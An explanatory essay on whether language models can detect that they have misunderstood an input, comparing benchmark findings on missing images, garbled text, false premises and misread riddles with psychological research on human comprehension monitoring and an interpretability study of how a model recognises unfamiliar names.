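# Can language models tell when they have not understood an input?

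## What it means to fail to understand an input, and to notice it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text, and often images, and produce text in reply. Some inputs don't make proper sense, because an attachment failed to upload, the message was garbled, or the question is about something that doesn't exist. A human reader can answer "I don't understand", though people often fail to notice that they should. It matters whether a language model can reliably say this too, because users usually see only the reply, and a fluent reply to a question the model misunderstood can look just like a reply to one it understood.

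### From input to answer

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a set of course slides, says this text usually amounts to between 5 trillion and more than 50 trillion tokens. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the predicted token with the one that followed, calculates how much each of the network's internal numbers (its weights) contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly.

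A network at this stage does little more than continue text. The slides give the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", which the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed with George W. Bush's name before going on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

Post-training turns the language model into an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first continue the next-token training on a smaller set of curated dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. People then choose between competing answers, and their choices train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and works from pairs of preferred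 and rejected answers. Whether "I don't understand your question" counts as a good answer depends on which examples the developers picked and what the people judging the answers liked.

When a user sends a message to the finished model, its weights stay fixed. Software splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, explains that the list includes fragments as well as whole words because new words appear constantly, and a list of whole words would leave the model with countless "unknown" items that it could not process. With fragments, the software can break an unfamiliar word into pieces the model was trained on. Each token becomes a vector, which is a row of numbers. The network's layers (96 of them in an illustration from lecture slides at UT Austin) adjust those numbers based on the surrounding tokens, so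 "bank" near "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" near "money". The network then produces a probability for every token on the list. The software selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

This procedure produces a full set of probabilities for the next token whether the input is a clear question, an invented word, a line of typing errors or a question about a picture that never arrived. It does not stop and report an error, so any sign that the model has not understood must be in the pattern of numbers inside the network or in the words it produces.

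### Understanding as something to test

Researchers can test whether a model has understood an input even if, as Barolo holds, models have mapped the statistics of human language without understanding a word of it the way people do. A reader who has understood an input can use it, by answering the question or carrying out the instruction. They can also explain it, by restating what it asks and why the answer follows, and question it, by pointing out whatever is missing or wrong. Researchers can give a model all of these tasks and grade the results.

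More than one test of understanding is needed because a right answer on its own is weak evidence. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports models that received no image, answered a question about it correctly, and justified the answer by describing visual features that did not exist. Those models passed the test of use but failed the test of explanation. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning of five openly available models on altered logic puzzles. They used the term "fortuitous correctness" for a step in which a flawed premise happens to lead to a correct conclusion. Fewer than 6% of steps fit this description, but a test that scores only final answers would miss them.

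A comprehension failure here means having no adequate interpretation of an input, which is different from ignorance. The question "How many people slept in the city of Ur on a given night four thousand years ago?" is clear, but nobody knows the answer. The remedy for ignorance is to look the fact up or admit to not knowing it. If a user asks "How many people slept there last night?" without having mentioned a place, nobody can tell which place the question is about, so it makes sense to ask the user.

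Benchmarks often test knowledge and comprehension together. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models abstain, or decline to give a definite answer, in six scenarios. Two scenarios test knowledge, using questions that have no agreed answer or concern events too recent for the training data. Three test comprehension, using false premises, contexts that lack key details, or requests with an unclear aim. The sixth, questions of personal opinion, fits neither category well. A single score across all six is therefore a poor measure of comprehension.

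In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the query a user sent, q, from the query the model in effect interpreted, q\*. They propose that a model which answers when it should abstain has answered the wrong question, rather than answered the right one incorrectly. They apply this even to questions with no known answer, which seems a stretch, since a model could take the question about Ur exactly as intended and still invent a figure. The distinction is still valuable because it separates errors in reading the input from errors in answering the query as read.

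### Six kinds of comprehension failure

The clearest case of failing to understand an input is when the input is missing, such as when a user asks what an X-ray shows but the file never uploaded. A person would notice at once. *MIRAGE* found no noticeable differences between models' descriptions of absent images and their descriptions of images that were present.

An input can also arrive as unreadable text. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) includes a stress test in which the instruction to translate a sentence began "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Models sometimes returned an error message or asked for clarification, but they frequently produced a valid translation, helped by the names of the two languages and the sentence itself, which the researchers had left intact. Models can therefore sometimes reconstruct text that a human reader cannot, and when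 they succeed, they have not failed to understand it. Text can also be partly legible. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) damages passages by deleting words, replacing them with filler such as "the" and "of", shuffling the letters inside them, or inserting irrelevant sentences ("Fish swim."), at rates from 10% to 100%.

An input may contain an unfamiliar term even when everything around it is clear. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models' ability to assess themselves, describes MetaMedQA, a medical test that includes questions about fictional concepts. An invented disease is difficult for a language model because software splits its name into familiar fragments before the network receives it, and nothing at that stage labels the whole name as new.

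Some inputs lack necessary information or allow more than one reading. For example, an arithmetic problem may ask for a shopkeeper's takings but omit the price, or a user may write "book it for Friday" without saying what to book. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proper response to such inputs as one that asks for clarification or covers several perspectives. A single answer with no caveat counts as a failure, even if the guess behind it was sensible.

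Other questions are incoherent or rest on a false premise. *Over-Searching* gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A model can decline to answer, or it can point out that leopards have no wings and perhaps answer a corrected question. It fails if it replies that leopards are indeed faster than most birds. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025) adds misused terms and contradictory conditions, such as two different values for the same quantity. Each condition may be fine alone, so a reader has to compare them to notice the contradiction.

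Finally, a reader may misread a sound input. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", which removes the trick because Monday is three days after Friday. They gave 30 such pairs to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 adults who tried the same items got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered versions. Of the models' errors on the altered versions, 90.8% came from looking for a trick.

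Fascendini and colleagues treat this as a matter of choosing the wrong reasoning strategy. It is also a misreading, because the model's answer fits the famous riddle better than the one it was given. Their test of memorization supports this view. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues saw the same pattern in 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles, where models confidently reproduced standard solutions that no longer applied. The riddle result has limits. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro read the large majority of the altered riddles literally.

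### Why misreading is the hardest to notice

In research on human conversation, *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes *not understanding* from *misunderstanding*. A listener who does not understand an utterance finds no complete interpretation, or finds several and cannot choose between them, and is aware of this. A listener who misunderstands reaches a wrong interpretation, believes it complete and correct, and is at first unaware of the error. McRoy and Hirst, in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*, say that people presume they have understood if nothing unusual turns up.

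In the other five kinds, the input has something unusual that a reader could find, at least in principle, such as a missing image, jumbled letters, or a price left out of the problem. A misread input contains no defect, so the only evidence of trouble is the mismatch between the input and the interpretation. A reader has no reason to look for that mismatch when the interpretation seems to work.

People usually discover a misunderstanding later, when the other person's next remark does not fit their interpretation. Hirst and colleagues distinguish cases in which the listener notices the problem from those in which the speaker does. A model that answers one isolated question gets no later remark against which to check its interpretation. If the user replies "that's not what I asked", it is the user who has noticed the problem.

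A model's confidence in its answer also does little to show whether it understood the question. A model that has effectively swapped the Monday question for the Friday riddle may be right to be confident that the horse's name solves the riddle. Gourabathina and colleagues argue more generally that a model should abstain when the question it was asked, q, differs from the question it answers, q\*, and that uncertainty about the answer to q\* is the wrong thing to measure.

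Hirst and colleagues' 1994 definition of not understanding includes awareness of it, a requirement that has to be dropped for language models. It is reasonable for a person who can make no sense of an input, but whether a model would be aware of this is in doubt. A fault that would stop a human reader can lead a model to misread the input with no sign that anything is wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that this happens when an image is missing, because the training data never include such cases. The model then infers a likely picture from the wording of the question and continues as if that picture were there.

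*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested something similar with school arithmetic problems. It added to each question a premise that the problem did not support. Some premises supplied a usable number, such as the price at which a character called Wendi sells each item. Others gave the model nothing to calculate with, such as Wendi's birth in Ohio. Although both kinds of premise were equally unsupported, models flagged the question as unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise supplied a usable number, and committed to an answer 9 to 37 points more often. The price filled a gap that would otherwise have shown that the question was unanswerable.

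### Monitoring and control

Noticing a failure and acting on it are separate abilities. Nelson and Narens (1990) give the standard account of the difference in *Metamemory*, which discusses how students manage their own learning. They divide mental processes into an object level, which does the work (reading, memorising, recalling), and a meta-level, which holds a running model of how the work is going. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level. *Control* is the flow back down, which can start, continue or stop an action. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. You learn nothing about the other end by speaking, so control needs monitoring as an independent source of information.

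In reading, monitoring is judging that a paragraph has not made sense, and control is rereading it, asking someone, or declining to answer questions about it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, points out that either can occur without the other. A system can have accurate information about its errors and not act on it, or it can act without any such information, for instance by applying the same policy to every input.

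A chatbot that asked for clarification after every message would catch every faulty input, but it would also raise a false alarm on every sound one. Testers therefore learn little from how often a model objects to faulty inputs unless they also know how often it objects to sound ones.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) applies the scheme to language models by treating attempts at a problem as the object level, and the model's self-assessments, together with a learned rule for acting on them, as the meta-level. It presents this as a practical translation, not a claim that models work like human memory. Liu and colleagues note that the literature applies "metacognition", the umbrella term for monitoring and control, to almost any case of a model reviewing its own output. In response, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) asks what exactly the model monitors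 in each finding, how we know, and whether the result changes what the model does next.

A useful warning about a faulty input requires three steps. First, the model's internal activity has to differ when the input is faulty, for example when a question about a picture arrives without the picture. Second, the model's confidence rating has to reflect that difference. Third, its response has to include a warning. The first two steps are monitoring and the third is control. If any step fails, the user gets an ordinary-looking answer.

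Researchers study the steps with different tools. To study whether a model registers a fault, they often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as answerability from the model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To study confidence, they can ask the model directly. Nelson and Narens, writing about people, compare introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer might have trusted the view through it, while a specialist in optics examines the telescope itself to learn where it is accurate and where it distorts. Similarly, a model's statement that it is "90% sure" should be treated as behaviour and checked against results.

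### Calibration and discrimination

There are two ways to check a model's confidence that it has understood an input. *Calibration* is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model should have understood about 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Research on reading uses other names for these measures. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call them absolute and relative accuracy in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, while Liu and colleagues call discrimination "sensitivity".

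The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of cases that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Zero is perfect.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two common measures of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input the model understood received higher confidence than a randomly chosen input it did not understand, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

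The Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation, which reading researchers favour, uses the same pairs but discards the ties. If C pairs are in the right order and D in the wrong order, gamma is (C − D) ÷ (C + D), which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation; human readers typically manage about 0.25. Both measures look only at the order of the ratings, so adding ten points to every one of them would change neither. (A further measure, the M-ratio, adjusts discrimination for how well the model does the task itself.)

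Suppose two systems each receive ten inputs and understand six. System A assigns 60% confidence to every input. System B assigns 95% to the six it understood and 85% to the four it did not.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six understood | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence on the four not understood | 60% | 85% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gamma | undefined | 1 |

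All of System A's cases fall into one bin, where confidence and the share right are both 0.6, so its calibration is perfect. But all 24 pairs of an understood input with one not understood (six times four) are ties. AUROC is therefore 0.5, and gamma is undefined because it excludes ties.

System B puts all 24 pairs in the right order but is badly calibrated. It was right in all six cases in the 95% bin, a gap of 0.05, and wrong in all four cases in the 85% bin, a gap of 0.85. Weighting the gaps by the number of cases gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. This figure depends partly on the choice of bins. If the 85% and 95% cases shared a bin, the average confidence would be 0.91 and the share right 0.6, so the error would be 0.31 for the same behaviour.

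System A's confidence is accurate on average, but it can't show which inputs the system misunderstood, because no cut-off separates the six from the four. A developer could make System B flag exactly the four misunderstood inputs by having it object whenever its confidence falls below 90%. To find that cut-off, though, the developer needs inputs for which someone has already established whether the system understood them. A user without such inputs who sees "85% confident" would reasonably assume that the system had understood, and would be wrong all four times.

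## How well people notice that they have not understood

Psychologists have studied how well people notice that they have not understood something since the 1970s, mostly with two methods. In one, they plant a fault in a text and see whether readers object. In the other, they ask readers to rate how well they understood several texts without faults, then compare the ratings with the readers' test scores. Adults do worse at both than most people would guess, though they seem to do better in conversation.

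### Faults that readers pass over

Ellen Markman, a developmental psychologist, first tested whether children notice missing information. In a preliminary study in 1977, she asked children in the first three grades of an American school to help her judge whether the instructions for a card game were clear. The instructions told players to turn over their cards and see who had "the special card", but never explained which card was special. Markman gave each child a series of increasingly pointed prompts and noted when the child mentioned the problem. The third-graders needed little prompting, but many of the first-graders did not mention it until they tried to play.

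Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave children short essays that contradicted themselves. In one, the bottom of the ocean was too dark for fish to see anything, yet some fish there recognised their food by its colour. Children noticed contradictions more often when the essay stated both sides than when they had to infer one, but even 12-year-olds accepted a sizeable share of essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies. The children missed contradictions even though they remembered the sentences when asked, could draw the inferences, and were generally willing to question Markman. To notice a contradiction, a reader has to think of both statements together and compare them, which the children could do but did not do unprompted.

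Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, found something similar in university students. In a pilot study, 24 students read a 1,600-word introduction to how people perceive the size of objects. The last key passage contradicted an implication of the earlier text, yet 92% of the students were fairly or very certain that they understood that passage. In a second pilot, the researchers told students that some versions of the text were difficult, so that they would not be embarrassed to admit confusion. This time 95% were confident, and interviews found no one who had noticed the contradiction but not reported it.

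The main experiment made the task much easier. Each of 94 students read three short texts, two of which contained a contradiction between the last two sentences. The researchers warned the students about contradictions, worked through a practice text with them, asked them to search, and let them take as long as they liked with the text in front of them. They recorded an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction and still rated their understanding 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. How often this happened depended on the length of the text and the wording of the last sentence:

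| | Contradiction worded as something already known | Contradiction worded as something new |
|---|---|---|
| One-paragraph text | 6% | 15% |
| Three-paragraph text | 23% | 51% |

The wording of a contradiction affects whether readers notice it, because it changes how they connect sentences. One text described frequent swings in voters' preferences. In one version, the last sentence explained "this stability". The word "this" makes readers look back for a stability they have already read about, and they find the swings instead. In the other version, the last sentence argued that confusion keeps people out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions". Readers take that as a new conclusion and add it to the rest without checking. Extra paragraphs probably make the contradiction harder to notice in a similar way, by giving readers more places to attach the last sentence.

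The ratings of understanding were of little help in telling the two outcomes apart. By the counts that Glenberg and colleagues give, students chose 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases where they had found the contradiction and in 68% of the cases where they had missed it. (The comparison is not entirely fair to them, since a student who has spotted a contradiction may quite rightly feel that they understood the text.)

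Their explanation is that readers assume by default that they understand, until they hit a problem such as an unknown technical term or two sentences they cannot link. McRoy and Hirst described the same presumption in listeners. It takes almost no effort, because the reader needs no separate process to check comprehension, and it is usually correct on familiar subjects. On new subjects, however, readers fail to understand more often and are probably also less able to detect it.

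### Predicting a test score

Few real texts contradict themselves in adjacent sentences, so we might learn little about ordinary reading from people's failure to notice planted faults. In *Calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein (1985) used texts without planted faults. Students read 15 short passages, rated how confident they were that they could recognise correct inferences from each one, and then took a test. The researchers calculated the correlation between ratings and scores separately for each student and called it "calibration", although it measures discrimination.

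The correlation was not significantly different from zero. *Enhancing Calibration* (Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues, 1986) adds that the students had the relevant principle from the passage in front of them as they made each rating. Neither practice nor giving the rating immediately before the test helped. The 1986 report extended the result to other kinds of test. In one experiment, half of 80 students had to pick out a sentence that had appeared word for word in the text, which calls for memory more than reasoning. Discrimination was mostly poor there too, whether the test came straight after the passage or later.

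These early results were probably too pessimistic. Wiley, Griffin and Thiede (2005), in *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension*, point out that each passage was a single paragraph with one question, which a reader could sometimes answer from prior knowledge without understanding or even reading the passage. One question is also an unreliable test, since a student who understood the passage can get it wrong and another can guess correctly. The 1986 report argued that unreliable tests could not account for the poor results, but the psychologist Maki notes that readers did beat chance in later studies that asked more than one question per text.

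Readers judged how well they had understood texts only a little better than chance. Wiley and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.27 between readers' ratings of their comprehension and their test scores, across 25 studies from Maki's laboratory. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies and found a correlation of 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.26. As a gamma correlation, 0.27 means that among pairs of texts that differed in both rating and score, readers put about 64% in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

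People can predict their performance far better with simpler material. For learned word pairs, Wiley and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual recall when people made the predictions after a delay. Someone who sees the first word of a pair can check whether the second comes to mind, which is exactly what they will have to do on the later test. A reader judging whether they understood an article doesn't know what the questions will be. Wiley and colleagues suspect that many readers also misunderstand the task, and judge how much of the text they can remember even though they will have to reason from it on the test.

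Children who understand less of what they read are also worse at judging whether their answers about it are right. Mirandola, Ciriello and colleagues (2018), in *Metacognitive Monitoring of Text Comprehension*, had 245 Italian schoolchildren answer questions on two texts and then mark their answers as right, wrong or unsure. The 27 children with poor comprehension judged their answers less well than other children of their age and typical third-graders did. Whether the typical readers were overconfident depended on the scoring. With the "unsure" answers left out, they claimed fewer correct answers than they had. If an "unsure" counts as a failure to say "wrong", primary pupils overestimated their scores by 22 percentage points and secondary pupils by 15. Zagato, Pizzigallo and colleagues (2026), in *How sure am I?*, studied 407 pupils and found that younger children did worse than older ones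 on informational texts and on questions that required an inference, but about as well on stories.

### Keywords after a delay

The best-known improvement comes from *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003), in which 66 students read six encyclopedia texts of more than 1,100 words each. One group wrote five keywords for each text right after reading it, another wrote keywords only after reading all six texts, and a third wrote none. The students then rated their understanding of each text and answered six questions about it. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) gives the correlation between ratings and scores as 0.27 without keywords and about 0.70 with delayed keywords. A correlation of 0.70 corresponds to ranking about 85% of pairs of texts in the right order.

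Keywords written immediately did not have this effect. Thiede and colleagues suggest that much of a text is still active in memory just after reading, so a student can produce five good keywords even for a text they did not follow. Later, the student has to rely on long-term memory and can easily think of keywords only for the texts they understood. Delay alone can't explain the effect, because the students who wrote no keywords had also read all six texts before rating any.

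The experiment is also one of the clearest demonstrations that better monitoring leads to better choices about what to reread. All three groups did equally well on the first test. The students were then told only their total score and chose which texts to reread, and the groups reread similar numbers of texts. The delayed-keyword group picked texts on which they had scored 27% on average and left alone those on which they had scored 78%. The students who wrote no keywords picked texts on which they had scored 44% and left alone those on which they had scored 55%, so they often reread the wrong texts. On the second test, the delayed-keyword group scored 71% on the texts they had reread, against 57% for the group without keywords and 51% for the group that wrote them immediately.

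Even when people monitor their understanding accurately, what they do next depends on their time and goals. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) notes that learners normally spend more time on items they judge difficult, but turn to easier ones when time is short or they need to recall only a few.

The keyword result has been extended to summaries in college students, but results with schoolchildren are more mixed. Summaries written after a delay gave college students gains similar to those from keywords. Engelen and colleagues cite a rise in the correlation from 0.28 to 0.60, found by Thiede and Anderson in *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, and one from 0.21 to 0.64 in a later study by the same pair. Thiede was an author of both summary studies and of the original keyword study. De Bruin, Thiede and colleagues found that delayed keywords raised the correlation to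 about 0.40 in sixth-graders. Engelen and colleagues, who included De Bruin but not Thiede, then used the same texts and tests with 255 sixth-graders. They found an average correlation of 0.10, and neither keywords nor summaries made any difference. The tests had only five questions per text and low internal consistency, which would hide a modest benefit. This is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the earlier study found a benefit with the same questions.

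Delay alone has also had mixed results. Wiley and colleagues cite one experiment in which readers judged their understanding better after a delay and another in which they judged it worse, and Xu and colleagues found that Chinese university students were more accurate without a delay. Across the research, tasks that make readers draw on their understanding before they rate it raise the average correlation from 0.24 to about 0.4. The 0.70 appears to be the top of the range.

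### How people infer that they have understood

*Learning, Remembering, Believing* (National Research Council, 1994) describes growing evidence that people infer whether they have understood something, even though it feels like direct observation. *Metacognitive Judgments and their Accuracy* (Koriat and Shitzer-Reichert, 2002) discusses the basis of such judgements in work on children's learning. On Koriat's cue-utilisation account, people rely on cues because they lack the direct access to the strength of a memory that an older view assumed. Some cues concern the material, such as how hard it looks, and some concern how the person studied it. Others come from the person's own experience, such as how smoothly the text read or how quickly something came to mind.

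According to Koriat's accessibility account, which concerns this last group, people feel they know something in proportion to how much comes to mind, whether or not it is right. In *How do we know that we know?* (1993), Koriat had people memorise meaningless four-letter strings. Those who could not recall a whole string reported what letters they could and judged whether they would recognise the string later. The more letters they reported, the stronger their feeling of knowing, and wrong letters added to it as well as right ones. Their judgements were still fairly accurate because most of the letters that came to mind were right. The same process can make people confident in a mistake. For example, someone asked for the capital of Australia may immediately think of Sydney, along with many true facts about the city, and so feel sure of the wrong answer.

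Familiarity can create a feeling of knowing before any answer has come to mind. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What determines initial feeling of knowing?*, gave people arithmetic problems that were too hard to answer instantly without practice. For each problem, participants had less than a second to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or work it out. Retrieval earned more points, but only if the right answer followed almost at once. Some problems were repeated many times, and participants gradually learned the answers and chose retrieval more often.

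Late in the experiment, Reder and Ritter showed some of the practised pairs of numbers with a different operation between them. The participants had no answers to these problems in memory, but they still tended to choose retrieval, and they chose it more often the more they had seen the two numbers together. Their feeling of knowing therefore came from the terms of the question rather than from a remembered answer. Relying on the familiarity of a question is sensible in everyday life, because people who have met a question many times have usually met its answer too.

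*Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* (Hausman and Kubik, 2023) describes a two-stage model of how people judge what they know. In this model, people first quickly check how familiar something seems. If it seems very unfamiliar, they give a low rating without searching their memory. If it seems very familiar, they may also skip the search, because they feel sure of what they would find. Hausman and Kubik use the model to explain why, among 210 readers of a text on minerals, those who stopped to judge their understanding remembered no more a week later than those who didn't. The readers who judged their understanding may not have properly tried to recall the text, or may have tried and retrieved too little.

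People can also miss an error in a question when its terms are familiar. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From words to meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. They had read the question aloud, so they had not overlooked the name, and the researchers had warned them that some questions might be faulty, so they were not keeping quiet out of politeness. The substitute has to be close in meaning to the original, since people noticed the problem when the question said "Nixon" instead of "Moses".

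Reder and Kusbit (1991) argue in *Locus of the Moses illusion* that people only roughly compare a question with what they know, and accept a match that is good enough. Ordinary speech is full of slips and loose wording, and conversation would be tedious if listeners stopped at each one. In the terms that Gourabathina and colleagues use for language models, a person who answers "two" has answered q\*, the question about Noah, without noticing that it differs from q, the question about Moses.

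In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of a few of these devices and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, often to their own surprise. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, when people had to tell the plot of a film or describe how to bake biscuits, so the illusion is not just general overconfidence. It was stronger for devices with many visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people can work out a good deal about such a device while looking at it, and mistake this for knowledge they have in memory.

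People can also believe they have understood a text and then have nothing to say when they try to explain it. *Self-regulated learning* (Hoffmann, 2021), an interview with Prinz, opens with this familiar experience. Trying to explain the text gives a person better evidence than the feeling of understanding did, because the attempt can fail. The same is true of the first-graders' attempt to play Markman's card game and of trying to come up with keywords an hour after reading.

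### When a cue can be trusted

A cue is valid when it rises and falls with actual understanding across the cases a person is comparing, so the same cue can be good for one comparison and useless for another. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein (1987) had students of physics and of music theory read texts from both fields and rate how well they expected to do. Across the two fields, the ratings were accurate, and physics students did do better on the physics texts, as they expected. Within a single field, the ratings were almost useless for predicting performance. A physics student's familiarity with physics is much the same for every physics text, so it can't show which texts the student failed to follow. According to the 1986 report, this explains poor monitoring in general, since judging how well one knows a subject is easier than judging what one has learned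 from a particular text.

The 1987 study is also the source of a well-known claim that experts judge their understanding less accurately than novices do. Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) re-examined the claim in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*, after people had cited it for almost 20 years. The evidence was weaker than the claim's reputation suggested, since expertise went with worse discrimination among the physics students but was unrelated to it among the music students.

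The 1986 report found that a practice test helped readers predict their final scores only modestly, and only when both tests drew on nearly the same knowledge. Doing well on one question about a text is therefore weak evidence that a reader will do well on a different one.

Ease of reading misleads people for a similar reason. Difficult sentences usually take more effort to read, so effort is a useful sign of difficulty in the wording. But a text can read smoothly and still leave out a step or contradict itself, and a reader can follow every sentence without working out how the sentences fit together. The students in the 1982 study missed contradictions planted in grammatical prose on subjects they had heard of, so they had few of the cues that normally alert a reader.

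### Asking for help in conversation

Someone reading alone has nobody to ask, but a listener who is lost can say "Huh?" to the speaker. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse et al., 2015) examined recordings of informal conversation in 12 languages from eight language families. In every language, listeners regularly signalled trouble and speakers fixed it, about once every 1.4 minutes on average.

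The signals fell into the same types everywhere. A listener who has caught almost nothing uses an open request such as "Huh?" One who has caught most of it can ask about the missing part ("Who?"), and one who has a good guess can ask the speaker to confirm it ("You mean your sister?"). Dingemanse and colleagues found that people prefer the most specific type they can manage. This saves the speaker work, since "Who?" needs a one-word reply while "Huh?" may need the whole sentence again. It also requires listeners to know fairly precisely which part they missed. On average, the request and the repair together took no longer than the remark that caused the trouble.

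This seems at odds with the correlation of 0.24 for texts. The situation probably explains part of the difference. A listener usually has to reply within a moment, and it is hard to reply to a remark one could not interpret, whereas a reader can always go on to the next sentence. A listener can also easily ask the speaker, who is present and knows what was meant. Hirst and colleagues noted that the next remark gives a further check.

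The two results also measure different things. Dingemanse and colleagues counted the problems that somebody noticed, and their recordings can't show how many misunderstandings went unnoticed. A high rate of repair is therefore not a measure of accuracy. Much of the trouble in conversation also comes from noise or from an unclear reference to a person or place, which a listener can detect more easily than a flawed argument. The evidence suggests that people who judge their understanding of a text poorly can still be quick to ask about a remark they could not make out.

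### A baseline for other readers

Educated adults sometimes miss contradictions and give fluent answers to questions about Moses and the ark, even after a warning, so these errors alone do not put a language model below the human standard. A more useful comparison would include false alarms as well as faults found, and the 1982 experiment measured both. With one-paragraph texts, students found 79% of the contradictions and wrongly reported one in the last two sentences of 15% of the consistent texts. With three-paragraph texts, they found 51% and raised a false alarm in 19%.

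The figure of about 0.25 for human readers corresponds very roughly to an AUROC of 0.62 or 0.63, but it is not directly comparable with the scores usually reported for models. The people in these studies usually predicted how well they would answer questions they had not yet seen, about a handful of texts of similar difficulty. Developers usually test a model's confidence in an answer it has already given, across thousands of questions that range from trivial to very hard. Both differences make the model's task easier. The physics and music students showed that it is much easier to judge which subject one knows better than to judge which text within a subject one has misread. A model could therefore score well above 0.63 on a mixed benchmark and still be no better than a student at telling which of several similar texts it has misread.

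The human baseline also depends on the kind of failure. The experiments on readers used subtle faults because there was no need to test whether adults notice obvious ones, such as a blank page. The standard to apply is close to perfect detection for a missing attachment or a garbled message, much lower for a false premise hidden among familiar words, and lower still for a text that reads smoothly but that the reader has misread.

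A chatbot can ask the person who wrote a message what it means, unlike a student reading an encyclopedia article alone. For short requests, it is therefore fairer to compare a chatbot with a listener in a conversation. Listeners do not catch every misunderstanding, but they ask questions often, and they ask about the specific part they missed.

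## Signals inside the model that something is wrong with the input

A chatbot can ask about the part of a message it has not understood only if that part makes some difference inside the network. Researchers look for such differences in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes the text. The best-studied example involves names and helps explain why a model may say it has never heard of one person but invent a fact about another.

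### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completed the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when it was only continuing text. When asked as a chatbot which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. Researchers at Anthropic described the circuit behind the apology in 2025. The circuit consists of features, patterns of activation that respond to a recognisable kind of content, such as sports or first names. Each feature can strengthen or suppress others later in the network.

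The model apologises by default because the chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the user has asked. A name activates "unknown name" features, which also push the model towards apologising. If the model learned a lot about the person in training, as it did about Michael Jordan, the name also activates "known entity" features, which suppress the other two groups. The features for basketball then determine the reply. For Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses those two groups, so the model apologises.

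The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the known-entity features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the equivalent features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Underspecified". Unexpectedly, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

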